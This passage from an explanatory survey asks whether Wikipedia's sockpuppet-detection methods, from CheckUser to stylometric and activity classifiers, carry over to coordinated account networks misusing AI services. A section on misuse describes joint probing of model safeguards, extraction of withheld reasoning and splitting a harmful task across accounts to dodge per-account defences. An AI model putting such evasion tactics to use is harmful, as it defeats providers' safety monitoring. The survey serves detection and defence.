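# Detecting coordinated accounts: do Wikipedia's sockpuppet methods work for misuse of AI services?

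## Sockpuppets, coordinated misuse and the records each leaves

A sockpuppet is an account that someone secretly runs alongside at least one other account on the same service. Wikipedia, which lets anyone edit and generally expects one account per editor, has long had trouble with them. In 2015 it blocked 381 sockpuppets belonging to a ring of undisclosed paid editors, in a case called Operation Orangemoody. AI companies now face what looks like a similar problem. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with the model.

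The methods that find a ring of Wikipedia editors might also find a network of accounts on an AI service. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, and its volunteers have investigated thousands of suspected rings and published the verdicts, so researchers can train classifiers (programs that learn from past examples to sort new ones) on real cases. Outside researchers cannot simply repeat this work on an AI service, because the company's logs are private.

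### Who counts as a sockpuppet

Researchers define sockpuppets differently, which affects what their results mean. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), a study of nine comment sites, used the broadest definition, which covers any account whose owner has at least one other, whether or not the owner hides this. It called the owner the "puppetmaster". A plainer word is "operator", meaning the person or organisation that controls a set of accounts. Many of the accounts in the study were fairly open about their shared ownership. Their owners used similar display names and apparently just wanted to keep different interests separate.

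Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy permits second accounts for many purposes. An editor may have one for use on public computers, one for a bot, or one for a topic that would cause trouble at home or at work if relatives or colleagues recognised the main account. Under the policy, owners should disclose the connection between such accounts unless doing so would defeat the purpose. Privacy accounts are therefore difficult for any detector, because correctly finding that two accounts secretly share an operator doesn't prove that the operator broke the rules.

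Ban evasion means opening a new account after a block on the old one. Wikipedia's policy counts this as sockpuppetry, but the research literature often does not. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) reserves "sockpuppetry" for accounts that one person uses side by side, and *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) likewise requires that the accounts overlap in time at some point. Wikipedia's archive includes both behaviours. Niverthi and colleagues extracted a ban-evasion pair (one account banned, the next one created afterwards) from 8,551 of its 18,707 sockpuppet groups. A classifier trained on "Wikipedia sockpuppets" has therefore probably learned from both behaviours, unless its developers filtered the data. The difference matters because someone who returns after a ban has learned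 something about what gives an account away.

On AI services, running many accounts at once and returning after a ban occur together. Anthropic describes networks in which thousands of accounts operate at once and a new account replaces each one the company bans.

The wider term "coordinated accounts" covers accounts that work towards one goal, whether one operator runs them all or several people act together. Wikipedians call an account a "meatpuppet" if its owner is a separate person whom a friend or an online community has recruited to take a side. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee decided in 2005 that, when nobody can tell whether a dispute involves one user with sockpuppets or several users with similar habits, the site may treat them as one user with sockpuppets. This rule is sensible for settling disputes but doesn't help with detection, since two friends have their own writing habits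 and daily schedules, and quite possibly separate internet connections.

### Three different tasks

"Finding coordinated accounts" can refer to three tasks. Account flagging is deciding whether a single account is abusive. Account linking is deciding whether two accounts have the same operator. Group detection is finding a set of coordinated accounts among all the accounts on a service.

Suppose an AI service has six accounts. P belongs to a user who keeps asking for something plainly forbidden. Q and R belong to one person, who uses one for work and the other at home and does nothing wrong with either. X, Y and Z belong to three people who have agreed to divide a forbidden job between them, and each sends only requests that look ordinary. A program that reads one account at a time can flag P but has no evidence against the other five. A program that perfectly identifies accounts with the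 same owner would link only Q and R, which is correct but doesn't help the safety team. X, Y and Z can be detected only if somebody compares requests across accounts and notices that theirs fit together.

Real data show the same gap, with a second account much easier to find once someone has found the first. Kumar and colleagues measured their classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 68% for deciding whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and 91% for deciding which of two candidate accounts shared an operator with a known sockpuppet.

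The 91% probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. The researchers had no confirmed cases, so they labelled two accounts as sockpuppets if both had posted from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) within 15 minutes of each other in at least three discussions. One of the features they gave the classifier was the number of sub-discussions the two accounts shared. The classifier may therefore have partly learned the labelling rule, even though the comparison accounts had posted in similar discussions.

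Grouping accounts by similarity is not enough to identify the malicious ones. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) applied clustering, which sorts items by similarity without any labels, to 1,988 editors of the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and 48 related pages. Most of the 176 resulting clusters reflected edits to one page or a few pages on a common topic. The technique was good at grouping accounts that made very similar edits, but it did not reliably separate the known malicious editors from the legitimate ones.

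### Four kinds of coordinated misuse

A distillation campaign is the large-scale, unauthorised collection of a model's outputs to train another model. Distillation itself is a normal technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A single request in such a campaign may be harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

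In joint probing of safeguards, several accounts try different ways round a model's restrictions and share what works, so that no single account collects enough refusals to stand out. A distillation campaign that began in July 2026 came close to this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract the internal reasoning that the service withholds from users. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 accounts were linked to the activity.

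A harmful task can also be split into harmless-looking parts, with each account asking for one part and somebody assembling the answers elsewhere. The usual remedy for splitting within one account is a stateful defence, which judges a request together with earlier ones. But the defence must link the new request to the earlier ones that belong with it. If ten accounts each ask for a tenth of the task, a defence that checks only the history of the requesting account has at most a tenth of the evidence.

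Some networks use AI services to run fraud or influence operations, for example by writing messages to victims or posts for invented people. The harm happens on other platforms, and the AI company sees the drafting. This kind of misuse is the closest to a classic Wikipedia sockpuppet ring, because both are meant to make a few people pass for many.

These differences affect which Wikipedia methods could be useful. Accounts in a distillation campaign tend to resemble one another because they collect the same sort of material in bulk, so a method that groups accounts by similarity could work well on them. The same method could find nothing in a split task, because the parts need not look alike. A good result on one kind of misuse is therefore little evidence that a method will work on the others.

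Proxy networks add a complication that has no close parallel among Wikipedia editors. They resell access to an AI model through many accounts, hiding who sends each request. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations". Anthropic found a proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. Because the reseller operates the accounts but its customers write the requests, a program could correctly link every account to the reseller and still not show which customer was copying the model. The agencies also report that teams of developers share premium subscriptions, so that one account carries the habits of several people. Wikipedia generally forbids shared accounts, so its detection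 methods can mostly assume one person per account.

### What each service records

Every method in this field starts from an event sequence, the time-ordered record of what an account did.

On Wikipedia an event is an edit. The public record shows the page, the time, the account name, the text added or removed, and usually a short comment describing the change. The dataset that Raszewski and De Kock released also stores the number of the preceding edit, which lets a reader reconstruct what changed. The page's later history shows whether another editor reversed the edit, which gives researchers a human judgment of it that they don't have to collect themselves. Niverthi and colleagues added the account's creation time and the time of its block. Registered editors' IP addresses are not public. A small group of trusted editors can look them up with a tool named CheckUser, but only with good cause.

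On an AI service, each event is a request. The company can keep private records of the text of the request and answer, the time, the model, the account, the payment details and network data such as the IP address. Anthropic used shared payment methods, coordinated timing, IP addresses and the technical data attached to requests to link accounts and trace them to particular laboratories. The US agencies recommend watching how heavily an account uses its subscription, whether a new account immediately reaches maximum use, and whether its traffic is on the scale of a large business. The company therefore has strong signals that a researcher using Wikipedia's public histories never sees.

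AI services also lack some of the records that Wikipedia research relies on. The most important is the record of which accounts edit the same page. Sockpuppets on Wikipedia have to edit the public articles they want to change, so when two accounts repeatedly edit the same obscure article, that is already some evidence of a connection. Requests to an AI model have no equivalent of the shared article. The closest substitute is a shared topic or prompt template, but a program has to infer it from the text, and many innocent customers share topics and templates too.

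AI services also have no equivalent of Wikipedia's reverts, where another editor can undo an edit and leave a note saying why. A service may refuse an individual request, but the requests in a distillation campaign may each give no reason to refuse. Confirmed examples for training a classifier must come from the company's own investigations.

Wikipedia edit comments are short, and Raszewski and De Kock name the shortage of text as a main obstacle to recognising an author. Requests to an AI model can run to many pages, but a script may have written them. Their style is then the script's, and it changes when the operator rewrites the script.

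AI companies seem to have more records per account than Wikipedia does. Niverthi and colleagues found that banned Wikipedia accounts whose owners later came back had made a median of 15 edits, while Anthropic's totals work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account. The Anthropic figure is an average over three very different campaigns, and many of the accounts may have made only a handful of requests. Anyone can read an account's whole visible edit history on Wikipedia, but an AI company has only the part of a campaign that passed through its own systems. According to the US agencies, the operators spread their traffic over several AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which automatically obscure user data.

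### From records to scores

One account may have three events and another three thousand. To compare them, a program turns each account's event sequence into a user embedding, a list of numbers with the same number of entries for every account. The simplest embedding is a list of counts, such as how many times an account edited each page. Suppose account A edited three pages 3, 4 and 0 times, account B edited them 6, 8 and 0 times, and account C edited them 4, 0 and 3 times. Cosine similarity, a common measure of likeness, multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A and B this gives 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum. For A and C it gives 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48. A and B count as identical even though B was twice as active, because the measure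 depends only on proportions.

Kumar and colleagues did much the same with features of writing style, and found that two sockpuppets of one operator were on average more similar to each other than to an ordinary user. A learned embedding uses numbers produced by a neural network, which is trained to place examples from the same operator close together and examples from different people far apart. Raszewski and De Kock train a network in roughly this way, but their embeddings describe single edits, so comparing whole accounts would take a further step. The numbers usually have no meaning that anyone can name, which is a drawback when a moderator has to justify a block.

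The program then turns an embedding, or the similarity between two embeddings, into a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which an account is flagged. Here is a made-up result for 100 accounts, 10 of them abusive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive or coordinated, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive or coordinated, 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of abusive or coordinated accounts that the program flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags, 4 of 90, or about 4.4%. People often confuse this last figure with the share of flags that are wrong, which counts the same four accounts but divides by the 12 flagged, giving 33%.

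AUROC measures how often a classifier scores an abusive account above an innocent one, counting ties as half. Comparing each of the 10 abusive accounts with each of the 90 innocent ones gives 900 comparisons. If the abusive account scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 90%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers, and most of the Wikipedia studies report it or something close to it. However, a safety team cannot use it to predict how many future flags will be wrong, because that depends on the threshold and the base rate. The same classifier has lower precision when its target is rarer.

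All of these measures also apply to links between accounts if we count pairs instead of single accounts. The 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs. If one operator runs all 10 abusive accounts, 45 of those pairs are true links, so the base rate is 0.9% for pairs, compared with 10% for single accounts.

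## How Wikipedia's investigators link accounts

Wikipedia's volunteers decide sockpuppet cases by comparing accounts manually, sometimes using private technical data. Any bias in how they choose and decide cases passes into the classifiers that researchers train on their verdicts.

### From report to archive

A case starts when an editor names two or more accounts and explains why one person seems to be abusing them. The rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page normally require the report to include "diffs", links that show exactly what an edit changed. For example, two diffs might show different accounts adding the same odd sentence to an article. The editor files the case under the name of the oldest registered account. The editor doesn't have to notify the accused, and in most cases shouldn't.

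A clerk (a volunteer who manages the cases) or an administrator (an editor who can block accounts) then compares the accounts' behaviour and decides whether they are probably connected. On request, a checkuser, one of the few editors with access to the CheckUser tool, also examines the technical data, but only if the report already contains clear behavioural evidence.

If the evidence is good enough, an administrator blocks the accounts. Sometimes an administrator suspects a link but isn't sure enough to block. Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets warns editors to expect such cases, because "determining sockpuppets isn't an exact science". The finished case goes into an archive, which clerks and checkusers consult in later cases.

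These investigations are slow. On 11 December 2025 the public list had about 80 unclosed cases, the oldest from mid-August. In 35 of them, a checkuser had already completed the technical check. The networks Anthropic described replace each banned account with a new one, so a process this slow would be of little use against them.

### What CheckUser reveals

A checkuser can look up which IP addresses an account has used and which accounts have used an IP address. The tool for this is an extension to MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. According to its manual, *Extension:CheckUser*, it also shows details of the browser, operating system and device. The default settings hide the most common values, such as the usual type of processor, because a match on them is much weaker evidence than a match on a rare phone model. The tool keeps records for 90 days by default.

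Even an exact technical match doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person. Accounts that share an IP address may belong to housemates, colleagues, or strangers whose internet provider sends their traffic through the same proxy server. One person can also appear under different addresses, since some providers change their customers' addresses often. Checkusers therefore report how likely a connection is, and somebody still has to weigh that against the accounts' behaviour.

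Wikipedia restricts the CheckUser tool because it exposes private information. Wikipedia's tech news page (2026) announced that checkusers without two-factor login would lose access from the second half of March. The software logs every check, and Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee has published how many each checkuser made (*Arbitration Committee/Audit/Statistics*), though one investigation may involve many checks or none. Except in extremely rare cases, checkusers will not publicly connect a named account with an IP address. Researchers who read the archive therefore see the verdict but not the technical data behind it, and a classifier trained on public edits has to reproduce some verdicts without the evidence checkusers used.

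These limits have not prevented every abuse. In 2015 a checkuser publicly tied an account to the chairman of the British Conservative Party, and the party denied the connection. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee later found the disclosure unjustified and removed the checkuser's access. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a group of administrators took control of the site, and an ally with CheckUser access fabricated data to try to clear one of them.

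### Orangemoody and Wiki-PR

Accounts in the Orangemoody ring searched Wikipedia for drafts and deleted pages about businesses and individuals, many of which editors had rejected as too promotional. The operators then demanded payment from the subjects to publish and protect an article, sometimes posing as Wikipedia administrators. The scheme left public traces because recently rejected subjects would reappear in new articles. One such article could easily come from an ordinary new editor with an interest in the subject, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts.

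Editors named the case after the first account they uncovered and spent two months investigating the rest. They could see from public edits what the accounts were doing, and checkusers helped find more of them. In August 2015 administrators blocked 381 accounts, and Wikipedia deleted more than 200 articles the ring had created. The investigators left the rest of the clean-up to other editors.

The 381 accounts were all blocked, but investigators only suspected many of them of belonging to the same group of people. The count may also be too low. If CheckUser kept records for only about 90 days, investigators could not have used it to find accounts that the operators had abandoned earlier in the year.

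Citations helped investigators identify the work of Wiki-PR, a Texas consulting firm that sold Wikipedia editing to companies. The firm planted articles on websites that accept contributions from anyone, then cited them on Wikipedia as sources. Repeated citations of the same websites led investigators to more of the firm's work. It also helped that several customers told journalists they had hired the firm. By October 2013, Wikipedia had blocked more than 250 accounts.

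The firm's chief executive objected that it paid hundreds of other editors who were "real people and not sockpuppets". If so, many of the blocked accounts may have been meatpuppets. Wikipedia's ban applied either way, since it covered the company's owners, employees and contractors. But a classifier trained on these accounts would be learning one operator's habits from edits that several people wrote.

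Blocking the accounts did not end the business. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, sent Wiki-PR a cease-and-desist letter and in June 2014 began to require paid editors to disclose who pays them. Former employees said another firm with the same founders continued to edit for clients.

### Wikimedia's detection project

In August 2020 the foundation's researchers began building models to help checkusers find sockpuppets. They considered estimating the probability that a given account is a sockpuppet, but chose to list the accounts most similar to it instead (Wikimedia, 2020). They thought a model that estimated the probability would mostly recognise abusive accounts that also happened to be sockpuppets. They also pointed out that earlier studies had tested such models on samples in which half the accounts were sockpuppets, whereas on the real site false alarms could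 far outnumber correct flags. A list of similar accounts doesn't label any of them a sockpuppet, and a checkuser can reject the bad suggestions.

The researchers preferred simple models whose results a checkuser could understand, even if they performed slightly worse. An investigator can check that two accounts edited the same five obscure articles, but not a distance between two learned embeddings. The researchers also wanted to avoid features tied to one language and calculations slow enough to delay a live investigation.

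They did not want to expose people who keep a second account private for a good reason, such as avoiding harassment. Wikipedia advises these people not to edit the same articles or topics with both accounts, so a tool that compares edited pages should mostly miss those who follow the advice. But it will also miss a malicious operator who is equally careful.

The researchers tested whether shared page edits could connect the accounts in known sockpuppet groups. They used Wikipedia's lists, which in September 2020 held 162,423 accounts in 18,491 groups. They examined the 996 groups with accounts active that year and linked two accounts whenever both had edited the same page. In 588 groups (59%), the links connected every account to all the others, directly or through other members. Another 399 groups (40%) had at least one account that shared no page with the rest, and the remaining 9 split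 into separate clusters.

Wikimedia concluded that page data could help identify about 60% of known groups. That estimate is generous because the calculation left out innocent editors, and a popular article would link thousands of them to any sockpuppet that edited it. Investigators also look for shared pages when they build a case, so the groups they have caught probably share more pages than the groups they have missed.

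The researchers' prototype used only edited pages and simple facts about each editor. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Similar Editors tool*, a page on the foundation's public task tracker, the developers planned to give it first to checkusers on the English Wikipedia, who would rate its suggestions, and later to patrollers, the editors who check new edits for abuse. The foundation had paused deployment by July 2023, and the task is now marked "declined". The foundation also took the older service behind the prototype, which Wikimedia Phabricator describes as "unowned and unused", out of production. This looks more like neglect than a failed test, so it is weak evidence about whether the method works.

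### Tools in use in 2026

Investigators still rely mainly on human comparison of accounts and on CheckUser. Editors can speed up the comparison with search tools such as *socksfinder*, which finds the pages that several given accounts have all edited.

A newer tool suggests cases to checkusers before anyone complains. The foundation's developers began work on it in August 2025 and have since marked the task as resolved. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* explains only that the software will use the site's "numerous signals" of fraud and abuse to point out suspicious accounts. One developer declined to discuss some of the tool's limitations in public. Secrecy makes it harder for sockpuppet operators to adapt, but it prevents outsiders from measuring how well the tool works. If it works, it could find sockpuppets that no editor would have reported.

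The other large change affects people who edit without logging in, whose IP addresses Wikipedia used to show to everyone. On 4 November 2025 the English Wikipedia began giving them temporary accounts instead, with names like "~2025-01234-78". *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reported that more than a thousand other wikis had already switched. Administrators can still see the addresses once they accept a special policy. Other editors must ask for permission, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page. Both groups may use the addresses only against vandalism, harassment and other abuse.

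Outside investigators have lost a useful source of data, the public IP addresses of some users. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia*, written before the change, listed these addresses among the public data that made investigations simple. The edit histories and case archives remain open, and *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) still recommends that journalists look for leads in the public investigations.

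In return, authorised editors have gained a simple way to link accounts. A feature announced in February 2026 looks up every IP address a temporary account has used within the retention period and shows the edits of all other temporary accounts that used the same addresses. It will presumably work well for one person at home and badly for a school, where many pupils share an address.

The foundation compared the 30 days up to 31 October 2025 with the 30 days from 13 November on four large sites, including the English and Spanish Wikipedias. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* reports no significant change in the total number of blocks or in blocks of registered accounts, while IP blocks fell as a share of the total. Enforcement evidently did not collapse, but we can't tell from the number of blocks how many sockpuppets investigators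 missed or whether each case took longer.

### What the verdicts leave out

Investigators examine only accounts that somebody has noticed, so an operator who gives each account its own topic, style and internet connection may never be reported. A technical check requires behavioural evidence first, so even the links confirmed with CheckUser are mostly between accounts that already looked alike. The archive therefore makes one operator's accounts seem more similar than they usually are.

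A made-up example shows how this could distort a test. Suppose Wikipedia has 60 careless rings and 40 careful ones, and investigators catch 48 of the careless rings but only 4 of the careful ones. A classifier that finds every careless ring and no careful ones would find 48 of the 52 rings in the archive, a recall of 92%, but its recall on all 100 rings would be 60%. An AI company that trained a classifier on its own past bans would have the same problem, and wouldn't know how large the gap was either.

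For *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, Mielinytė and Ross (2023) collected 20,361 sockpuppet accounts from Wikipedia's block records and kept the 2,483 that had contributed to discussion pages. As innocent examples, they used unblocked editors, pairing each sockpuppet with one who had contributed to the same discussion page at around the same time. Nobody had investigated these editors, so a few may also have been sockpuppets.

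A better comparison group would be accounts that looked similar enough to draw an accusation but turned out to belong to different people. Wikipedia does not archive these accounts together, so a researcher would have to find them in individual case pages, which follow a standard layout but contain the evidence and findings as free-text comments. Most classifiers trained on Wikipedia's verdicts have therefore learned to tell sockpuppets from ordinary editors rather than from innocent lookalikes, which is the distinction investigators mainly need help with.

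Some verdicts are also wrong. Mielinytė and Ross describe the current procedure as laborious and prone to human error. They regard false accusations as harmful because a wrongly blocked editor may lose trust in Wikipedia or stop contributing. Unless someone overturns the block, the innocent account also stays in the data as a sockpuppet, so a classifier that correctly clears it gets a lower score.

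## Experiments with hand-chosen features on Wikipedia

The first classifiers for Wikipedia's sockpuppets used hand-chosen features, which are measurements a researcher selects and programs, such as how many edits an account makes per day. Their reported accuracies range from 69% to 99.8%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers chose their accounts, and the 99.8% figure is the least believable.

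### Four kinds of feature

Style features describe how someone writes. They include punctuation, habitual errors such as "a" before a vowel, and the frequency of function words like "the", "my" and "since". People use function words whatever the topic, so they can help identify a writer across different discussions. Identifying authors from such habits is called stylometry.

Activity features describe what an account does and when. They include edits per day, the average gap between edits, and the number of namespaces (areas of the site, such as articles, discussion pages and user pages) in which the account edits. They also include the revert rate, which is the percentage of an account's article edits that another editor directly undid. For example, if other editors directly undid three of an account's nine article edits, its revert rate is 33%.

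Content features describe what the account contributes. A simple one is the average amount of text it adds per edit, and more elaborate ones represent the meaning of that text.

Account features, such as the number of digits in the username, come from the registration data. Another account feature is the time between registration and the first edit, which may be long if an operator registers several accounts at once and keeps some in reserve.

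Researchers calculate these numbers for accounts already known to be sockpuppets or legitimate, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Most of the studies tried a support vector machine, which separates the groups with a boundary, or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree classifies an account by a series of tests, such as whether its revert rate is above 20%.

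### Linking accounts by writing style

Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, tested whether writing style could settle real investigations. They collected 77 cases, 41 confirmed by investigators and 36 rejected. They used only comments from discussion pages, because Wikipedia's articles have a fairly uniform style. For each case, they trained a support vector machine with 239 features on comments by the suspected operator and by uninvolved editors on the same pages. They then classified each comment by the accused account and took a majority vote, breaking ties with a coin toss. Voting helped them use the limited text available, since accused accounts had written only about eight comments each on average.

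Some of the useful features were errors the researchers had noticed while reading the cases. An editor named -Inanna- regularly left out the space after a full stop, and so did Altau, an account investigators confirmed belonged to the same person. When the researchers removed one group of features at a time, performance fell most without the function words, followed by these personal quirks.

The program got 53 of the 77 cases right, or 68.8%. A program that upheld every accusation would have got 41 right. The published precision and recall imply that the program found 31 of the 41 confirmed cases and wrongly upheld 14 of the 36 rejected ones, a false positive rate of 39%. That rate is far too high for automatic blocking, but the rejected cases were a hard test because they involved innocent accounts that looked like sockpuppets, a kind that most later datasets leave out.

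A few of the program's errors may not be errors. The researchers found investigators' remarks on four of the confirmed cases that it missed. Investigators had called one connection only "possible", and their comments on another suggested a meatpuppet, whose style would naturally differ. The other two cases were ties that the coin toss had decided wrongly.

Many of these studies report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The program's F1 was 0.72. Upholding every accusation would give 0.69, because F1 can be high when a program finds all the true cases, even if it also makes many false accusations. On a subset of 49 cases, adding the hour and weekday of each comment raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.72.

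More data barely improved the results. In a follow-up, *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013) gathered 623 cases and trained the classifier on the differences between two editors' features. It reached an F1 of 0.73, while labeling every pair as sockpuppets would give about 0.66. Only 105 of the 318 negative cases were rejected accusations. The researchers built the other 213 from editors whom nobody had accused, and did not report separate results for the rejected accusations, the harder group.

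Writing style is much less useful for flagging a single account. Mielinytė and Ross rebuilt the 239 features and trained classifiers to separate sockpuppets in general from genuine editors, with no suspected operator for comparison. The version that found the most sockpuppets caught 38.5% of them and wrongly flagged 20.8% of the genuine accounts. This is not very surprising, because one operator's accounts may all omit the space after full stops, but different operators have little reason to share that habit. Analysing style also requires discussion comments, and Mielinytė and Ross had to discard most of their sockpuppets for lack of them.

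### Flagging accounts by activity

Yamak, Saunier and Vercouter (2016), in *Detection of Multiple Identity Manipulation in Collaborative Projects*, calculated 11 features, including edits in each of six areas of the site, the revert rate, and the average amounts of text added and removed. They left out writing style, arguing that operators can change it more easily than their behaviour. Their sample had 5,000 blocked sockpuppets, all from groups of more than three, and 5,000 unblocked accounts that had been active for over a year.

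A random forest classified 99.8% of these accounts correctly. A Bayesian network, which works with probabilities for ranges of feature values, was almost as accurate. Yamak and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that their features were robust, but their other four classifiers scored only between 50% and 78%. They warned that the two best classifiers might have learned peculiarities of the dataset. The revert rate was the most informative feature.

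Sakib and Spezzano (2022), in *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, combined features of an account's activity with features of the meaning of its contributions. They used about 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets and reached an F1 of 0.82, or 0.73 when the classifier had only the account's first edit. The first-edit result would be more useful, because a moderator could act before the account did much damage. How good 0.73 is depends on the share of accounts that are sockpuppets. Flagging every account would give an F1 of 0.67 if half were sockpuppets, but only about 0.26 if 15% were.

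Baamer and Boicu (2025), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia Using Machine Learning and Voting Classifiers*, reused Sakib and Spezzano's data. They merged each account's edits into one record, which gave them about 116,000 accounts, and trained seven classifiers on 21 features, four of them from the username. They also combined the classifiers by voting, using either each classifier's predicted label ("hard" voting) or its estimated probabilities ("soft" voting). The best combination had 88% accuracy and 87% precision, hardly better than the best single classifier.

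The 88% is less impressive than it looks because a program that called every account genuine would score about 85%, given 17,000 sockpuppets among 116,000 accounts. At least one classifier, the random forest, seems to have done this at first. It made the same 3,240 errors on about 23,125 test accounts with 7 features as with 11, and its published scores match those of a program that flags no accounts.

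The reported precision and recall also appear to be averages over both groups, weighted by size, so they mostly reflect performance on the more numerous genuine accounts. If the test set did contain 3,240 sockpuppets, the published averages imply that the best classifiers found fewer than half of them. Baamer and Boicu write that the accounts every classifier got wrong all belonged to genuine editors, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

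### Flagging and linking on the same data

The style results suggest that linking is easier than flagging, but they come from different samples. Kumar and colleagues tried both tasks on the same nine comment sites, with 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups. The sockpuppets averaged 699 posts and ordinary users 19, a gap that would have made flagging trivially easy. The researchers therefore compared each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who had posted about as often and in the same discussions.

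As the first section reported, the AUROC was 68% for flagging and 91% for linking. Individual sockpuppets in this study looked much like ordinary users. The word "I" made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of ordinary users', and moderators had deleted 11% of sockpuppets' posts and 8% of ordinary users'. No single group of features reached an AUROC above 59%. Pairs were much more distinctive. Two sockpuppets run by the same operator had posted together in 6.57 sub-discussions on average, compared with 0.33 for two random ordinary users.

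Activity features alone linked accounts with an AUROC of 86%. These included the number of shared sub-discussions, the feature that overlaps with the labelling rule. Features of the community's response, such as downvotes and deletions, reached only 56%. The advantage of linking over flagging is probably real, since the Wikipedia style results also support it, but the labels may explain much of its size here. The linking test was also fairly easy because there were only two candidates to choose between. An investigator may have thousands, with no guarantee that any of them is right.

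### Why the scores range so widely

*Catching Sockpuppetry in Wikipedia* (2023), a literature review, ranked random forests above support vector machines, partly because the best published accuracy was 99.8% for random forests and 92.6% for support vector machines. The samples behind such figures differ too much for that comparison. The last column below gives the score of a program that accuses either every account or none. For AUROC, it gives the score of a program that guesses at random.

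| Study | Task | Sample | Best score | No-skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solorio and colleagues, 77 cases | Linking | 41 confirmed, 36 rejected | 68.8% accuracy | 53% |
| Solorio and colleagues, 623 cases | Linking | 305 confirmed, 318 negative | F1 0.73 | about 0.66 |
| Yamak and colleagues | Flagging | 5,000 sockpuppets, 5,000 long-active accounts | 99.8% accuracy | 50% |
| Sakib and Spezzano | Flagging | 17,000 sockpuppets and genuine accounts | F1 0.82 | depends on the mix |
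| Baamer and Boicu | Flagging | about 116,000 accounts, roughly 15% sockpuppets | 88% accuracy | about 85% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Flagging | Matched ordinary users | AUROC 68% | 50% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Linking | One true and one false candidate | AUROC 91% | 50% |

Balanced samples, which have as many sockpuppets as genuine accounts, make precision look higher than it would be on Wikipedia itself. But they do not explain Yamak and colleagues' high scores, because other researchers also used balanced samples and scored far lower.

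Their choice of genuine accounts is a more likely cause. An account active for over a year has had time to build up edits across the site, while many sockpuppets are blocked early. Yamak and colleagues chose long-active accounts to avoid including undiscovered sockpuppets among the genuine ones. But this also excluded genuine newcomers, who are probably the easiest people to mistake for sockpuppets. A classifier could do well on this sample by separating established editors from everyone else.

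Some features also reflect the discovery of the sockpuppet. Yamak and colleagues calculated revert rates from the histories of accounts that were already blocked. Editors may have undone some of those edits because they had recognised a sockpuppet, and a classifier looking at a new account would not have that information yet. Account age has a similar flaw. Baamer and Boicu added it after noticing that sockpuppets had much shorter lives, but a block ends an account's activity, so a short life may be a result of getting caught.

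Mielinytė and Ross's matched sample reduces this problem because they counted each genuine editor's contributions only from the period when the paired sockpuppet was active. On this sample, a random forest with Yamak-style features found 69% of sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 30% of genuine accounts. The comparison is not quite fair, because their data covered only discussion pages and they could rebuild just 5 of the 11 features, which did not include the revert rate. However, Yamak and colleagues cite an earlier system that used activity features without the revert rate and scored 71.3% on 15,000 cases. About 70% therefore seems a reasonable estimate for activity features that don't depend on other editors' reactions.

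Another possible cause is leakage, which occurs when information about the test accounts gets into the training data. Researchers normally test a classifier on accounts it was not trained on, but leakage can still occur if one operator's accounts are in both sets. The classifier can then learn that operator's habits instead of traits that sockpuppets share. Suppose an operator has six accounts in a sample, and the researcher randomly puts two-thirds of all accounts into the training set. For each of the operator's test accounts, the chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is 1 − (1/3)⁵ ≈ 99.6%.

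Baamer and Boicu raised this objection to the work of Yamak and colleagues, and added that the sample contained duplicate accounts. Baamer and Boicu's own random split may have the same weakness. The data columns they kept include the username and the verdict but not the operator, so they had no direct way to keep one operator's accounts on the same side of the split.

Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the 99.8%. Yamak and colleagues must have had at least 82,000 eligible accounts from which to choose their 5,000 sockpuppets, so a group of ten would on average have contributed fewer than one, though the largest groups, with up to 557 members, could have contributed many. Leakage and duplicates should also have helped the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training accounts, yet it scored only 63%. The researchers suspected an undetected peculiarity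 in the data, and that remains a plausible explanation.

### Results that hold up, and tests still missing

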